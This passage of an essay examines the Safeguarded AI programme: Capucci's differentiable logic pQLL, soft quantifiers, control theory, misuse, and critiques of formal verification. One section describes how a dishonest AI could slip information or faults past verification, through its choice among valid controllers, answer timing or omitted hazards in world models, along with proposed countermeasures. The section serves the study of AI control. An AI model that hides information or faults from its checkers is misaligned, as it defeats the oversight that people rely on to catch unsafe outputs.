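It is less clear why pQLL trains better networks. Flinkow and colleagues suspect that its closeness to max and min helps, but they could not separate this from the effect of letting losses fall below zero. On clothing and footwear, the softest version, p = 1, reached 97.4%, while p = 10 reached 88.0%. This gives some reason to doubt that closeness helps, though the runs at p = 10 varied widely. They call the lack of an explanation their biggest theoretical limitation. They also have no bound that would let engineers infer from a network's test loss how often it meets the hard specification.

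Whether the approach scales to larger networks is also an open question. The image classifiers had two convolutional layers, with four and eight channels, because verification takes far more computation as networks grow. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with under four for training. The paper reporting the experiments calls them purely demonstrative, and none involved anything like a controller for a physical system. Neither paper proves a result that extends a requirement on a network to the machine around it, though this was one of the project's aims.

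### Quantifiers

The word "predicate" in the project's title refers to a logic with quantifiers, such as "for all" and "there exists". pQLL handles these only over finite lists, where "for all" joins the cases with "and". Stating robustness requires "for all" over a continuous range of images.

Capucci had worked on this before the main paper, in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning* (2024). The approach that he and his colleagues now want to develop interprets soft quantifiers as integrals over a probability distribution. In effect, the sum in the formula for "and" becomes an average over all inputs. Suppose that a requirement has degree 2 on 99% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 1%. At p = 1, this kind of "for all" gives

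1 / (0.99/2 + 0.01/0.5) ≈ 1.94

which is well above 1 even though the requirement fails on one input in a hundred. At p = 10 the result is 0.79, and at infinite hardness it is 0.5, the value at the worst inputs. A soft quantifier therefore gives training a smooth target, but a safety claim needs the hard one.

The training formula already uses both hard and soft quantifiers. The highest loss within ε is hard, and the average over examples is soft, with p = 1. Capucci and colleagues want a logic in which each variable has its own hardness, so that the whole formula becomes a single statement with one set of proof rules. They would then have to show that the integrals behave as quantifiers should in a hyperdoctrine, which they say caused difficulties in Capucci's 2024 paper.

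Adding quantifiers has also been difficult in other quantitative logics. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that it often means losing either completeness, the property that every valid statement has a proof, or the continuity that training relies on. Capucci's version is also harder to check by computer than earlier differentiable logics, because it draws on real analysis and probability. In 2025, Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya, Capucci and three others presented an extended abstract on quantifiers for differentiable logics in Rocq. The full theory has not yet appeared, and the November 2026 version of the main paper still describes it as the "natural next step".

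## What Capucci has said about the programme, and the objections

Capucci has said little in public about whether the programme is a good idea. His fullest statement is a comment of 18 August 2025 on the n-Category Café, a group blog about category theory. It appears below the post *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, in which Baez described a gathering of the programme's researchers in Bristol and admitted to "profoundly mixed emotions" about the project. Capucci defended the programme, then added a paragraph answering Baez.

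There is little else from Capucci about the programme. He maintains the public archive of the Category Theory Zulip, a discussion forum, but he did not reply when Baez posted a draft of *Category theorists in AI* (2025) there and listed Capucci's project in the discussion. He also did not post in *Luddism (Anti-AI Sentiment)* (2026), a thread about writing with chatbots, or in *AI and formalization* (2026), where Baez raised the danger of AI companies producing formal proofs that people can't understand. Capucci says on his homepage that he posts much more often on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, than on his blog, so he may have said more there. He does not discuss whether AI could escape human control in the comment or on his homepage.

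### A new kind of control theory

Capucci calls the work "next-gen control theory". Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system by measuring it and reacting. As a simple example, let f be the grid's deviation from 50 hertz, d a constant extra demand for power, and u the extra power that a controller requests, in units that make

df/dt = u − d

If the controller reacts only to the present deviation, with u = −kf, the grid settles at f = −d/k and never gets back to 50 hertz. Suppose the controller also keeps a running total z of past deviations and sets u = −kf − mz, with k and m positive. The total stops changing only when f is zero, and then −mz equals d, so the controller's memory holds a copy of the disturbance. To cancel a disturbance completely, a controller must contain a model of whatever produces it, a general rule that engineers call the internal model principle. Capucci's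 homepage lists a modern version of this principle among his research goals, so "control theory" describes a long-standing interest of his.

The new part is the use of machine learning to run safety-critical processes. Capucci thinks that many industrial processes are very inefficient. His example is the balancing of electricity grids, and he says much of the ecological transition depends on it. He writes that human experts now do most of this balancing. That is a fair description of planning which power stations should run, but automatic controllers like the one above already make the second-by-second corrections. ARIA's May 2026 thesis classes most of its own grid examples, such as dispatch and transmission planning, as decision support, where a tool could recommend a plan with a guarantee.

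Capucci thought that this part of AI had a realistic chance of doing a lot of good fairly soon, and he contrasted it with "glorified chatbots". That contrast now looks weak, because ARIA's thesis describes a toolkit for "fleets of AI agents", which run on the same general models as the chatbots. Those models have also become much better at finding proofs. In an early 2025 essay defending the programme's family of methods, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann reported that within a year language models had gone from solving 26% to solving 63% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems written for proof-checking software. ARIA's thesis cites a later test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a general model from the AI company Anthropic, rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.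 Capucci may have been criticising chatbots as products and not the models behind them, but his programme now relies on those models for the search that it once planned to build specialised AI to do.

His prediction about industrial processes is untested. The problems in miniF2F come with exact formal statements, so a model only has to find the proofs. For a grid, someone has to write the world model and the specification first, and success in pure mathematics is only weak evidence that this will go well. According to a forecast in the thesis, verified grid balancing and similar applications could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. ARIA is starting with cybersecurity, where there is a precedent. In an earlier US military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real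 systems, including a manned helicopter.

### Old ingredients

Capucci says that a lot of the work combines things that already exist, and that the innovation is "mostly in doing all of it at once". His examples of existing work include program verification, languages for probability, and model checking (in which a program examines a system's possible behaviours for violations of a specification) and its newer neural versions.

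It also includes a method that Baez developed with Kenny Courser for joining systems. The method describes each system together with its boundary, and joins two systems by gluing them where their boundaries match. For example, a model of an epidemic in one town can be glued to a model of the next town at the group of people who travel between them. Baez's team uses this mathematics in epidemiology, and he says it helped inspire DOTS.

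Capucci's own projects support what he says about the ingredients, since assume-guarantee reasoning and linear logic both date from the 1980s. But combining them has been harder than "putting together" suggests. Lyapunov functions needed a separate construction, and pQLL has a puzzling extra rule. ARIA makes a similar point in its thesis about the programme's software infrastructure. Databases, version control and proof assistants have each "matured substantially in isolation", and ARIA is betting on integrating them.

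### Misuse and responsibility

Capucci believes the programme will do more good than harm, though he admits that he may be "young and delusional". He also accepts that people could misuse the technology, but gives no example. Missile guidance is one possibility, since a verifier that accepts a Lyapunov function showing that a power grid settles after a disturbance would also accept one showing that a missile returns to its course after a gust of wind. ARIA makes the tools open source or permissively licensed by default, so the mathematicians will have little say in who uses them.

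Two days earlier, another commenter, Colin Rust, had raised the related problem that techniques meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. Rust gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's ratings that helped make chatbots useful. Rust still thought people who aim at safety are more likely to promote it than people who aim at something else.

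The case for a net benefit is strongest in cybersecurity. Ammann makes this case in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. An AI that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Software proven to have no exploitable bugs mainly helps defenders, at least against attacks that the proof's assumptions cover.

In his final paragraph, Capucci argues that category theorists in general work at such a level of abstraction that they can't exclude harmful uses of their results. He thinks retreating to an ivory tower would waste the privilege and resources that society has given them. The best they can do, he says, is to present their work in ways that encourage good applications and to be politically active.

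Baez accepts the premise, and his own career illustrates it, since mathematics he uses to model epidemics has ended up in an AI programme. He says he is wavering between continuing to develop powerful applied mathematics while trying to nudge it towards good uses, and avoiding it if the possible harm is large. He is reluctant to develop it without trying to influence how it is used, which he regards as avoiding responsibility. But working only on safe and beautiful subjects, such as the mathematics of music, would also feel to him like shirking. He and Capucci agree that abstraction is no excuse for ignoring consequences and that withdrawing has drawbacks.

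They disagree about whether to work on AI. In *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), Baez wrote that he dislikes hot topics and that people mainly use AI to make the rich and powerful richer and more powerful. He also described Symbolica, a start-up that raised $30 million for an approach based on category theory and hired several category theorists, some of whom its founder later fired. When he published *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), he regretted not having mentioned that AI wastes energy and that companies hope to use it to lay people off. These are mostly objections to the AI industry. Baez was glad that the UK was paying for safeguarded AI and thought that good mathematicians would improve its chances.

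Capucci's advice to frame the work positively seems weak by itself, because a framing doesn't restrict what somebody who downloads the code can do with it. Political action could do more, though Capucci doesn't say what sort he has in mind. In a reply that Baez reposted below his article, Julian Rohrhuber pointed to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, a warning about nuclear weapons that he credits with preparing the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thought category theorists had a particularly strong reason to consider their responsibility, because AI is involved in a kind of arms race.

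In the same discussion, the mathematician Tom Leinster said he was suspicious of ARIA, partly because it seemed to have links to the military and intelligence world. Corfield, whom ARIA funds, answered that he had seen no reason for suspicion. ARIA's thesis does cover some of the political questions, including how the people a system affects should help decide which risks are acceptable, and how institutions can stay accountable once they rely on verified AI. One strand of the programme is about these questions.

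### Whether a dishonest AI could pass the checks

A commenter called Alex objected below Baez's August post that filtering the output of neural networks is not enough, because they can be deceptive, and wanted a theory of what happens inside them. Baez replied that Dalrymple is deliberately agnostic about how powerful AI will work. He compared the AI to a genie in a box, with Dalrymple designing the box. Baez made the same distinction in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (2026), a Zulip thread started by a user called Moby-Dick. He wrote that the programme is about telling an AI exactly what to do and checking the result, and is "not exactly" about alignment, which concerns an AI's own aims.

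This is a good answer if the checks leave the AI no useful freedom. But if 1,024 different controllers all meet the specification, a dishonest AI's choice among them can carry log₂ 1024 = 10 bits of hidden information. The AI could also choose a controller with a fault that the specification doesn't exclude. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, engineers can limit the information in the choice. One reader of her essay pointed out that the time an AI takes to answer could leak more, and even one bit per question adds up over thousands of questions.

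Requiring a unique answer also narrows what the AI can be used for. Another reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify. Dalrymple later estimated that tasks of this kind could eventually account for 5–12% of GDP, with perhaps fifty tie-breaking rules to single out one answer, according to the notes and introduction that The Cognitive Revolution published with his July 2026 interview. That would be a large market, but most work would still be left to AI without this protection.

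Alex's worry is harder to answer when AI helps write the world model. A dishonest assistant could leave out a hazard, and every later proof would be valid but misleading. Ammann therefore opposes automating this step completely. She wants AI to suggest edits and look for counterexamples while people write models that other people can audit. ARIA's thesis lists as an open question how much the programme can gain from AI, since this depends on how aligned and reliable the AI models are.

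### Modelling people

A broader objection is that nobody can write down a good enough model of the world. Andrew Dickson makes it in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay that Ammann quotes at length. The essay criticises *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), the position paper that named this family of methods. Dickson says that the proofs it proposes would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. When engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, they proved nothing about the physical process of landing.

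Ammann replies that a model can be inexact and still support a valid proof, provided that it allows for everything the real system might do. If a machine's temperature always stays below 50 degrees, a model that specifies only this limit is vague but true. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. Its drawback is that it also allows for things that never happen, so using it means rejecting some safe designs. Ammann gives the example of testing whether a virus could infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. A test that rejected every virus with a possible match would also reject some useful gene therapies.

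She adds that engineers don't have to verify everything a powerful controller might do. In one design, a simpler controller serves as a backup. The verifier checks at least two steps ahead that the system will stay in a condition from which the backup could recover. If it would not, the backup takes over. This makes the proof much easier, although it still needs an accurate model of the next few steps and of the recovery.

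People are the hardest part to model. One reader asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann didn't answer, but another reader suggested limiting how many bits an AI may communicate to a person, assuming that short enough messages are harmless, and admitted that nobody knows a safe limit. Ammann concedes much of the point in her essay. She thinks the methods suit subjects with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She considers them less suitable where the result depends on individual people whose actions don't average out, and not promising for chatbots.

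Averaging can fail even on a grid. Suppose a million households each have a demand with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If their demands vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of only 1 megawatt. If the correlation between any two households is just 0.01, perhaps because many of them respond to the same price or watch the same football match, the standard deviation of the total is about 100 megawatts. A sound model has to allow for such common causes, but if it allows for too many, no useful controller will pass verification.

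Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* was among the critiques that prompted the essay, doubts that useful models of this kind are feasible at all. In a reply below the essay, he complained that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the methods can work, but to the dangers of near-future AI when asked why they matter. Ammann's best answer is that verified software and safer infrastructure would limit the damage that a rogue AI or a malicious person could do, even if the methods never applied to AI in general. This aim is narrower and easier to defend. Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposal "vaporware". Another reader thought this unfair because the position paper was less than a year old, but in May 2026 ARIA's thesis still described convincing demonstrations as a goal of the programme.

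The thesis also lists epidemiology and macroeconomics as possible applications. For scientific models like these, it suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an economy can still be wrong about how people will behave, so verifying consistency would give a much weaker guarantee than the one planned for a grid. Capucci's comment doesn't discuss either objection, but Ammann also considers his main example, grid balancing, a good fit.

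### Dalrymple's change of emphasis

Dalrymple still supports using untrusted AI inside a container. According to the notes to his July 2026 interview, his original plan relied on international coordination to make everyone use AI safely, but he now thinks countries' incentives rule this out, citing China's drive to make its own advanced chips. He expects rogue AIs to appear alongside many well-aligned ones. The purpose of the formal tools would now be to let the well-aligned AIs prove things to one another and form a defensive coalition.

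According to the programme's introduction, which an AI model wrote, Capucci's estimate of the chance of catastrophe has fallen from above 70% in 2022 to below 5%. Much of the change comes from his conversations since 2025 with models whose answers he has begun to find wise. He says he can't transfer this evidence to anyone else, so other people have little reason to adopt his figure.

Containing the models is less urgent if Dalrymple is right about them, though proofs would still be useful between parties that don't trust each other. If he is wrong, containment matters more, but no agreement requires anyone to use it. Capucci's argument from August 2025 depends on whether the tools can help run a grid or a factory better than operators and existing controllers already do, not on such an agreement.
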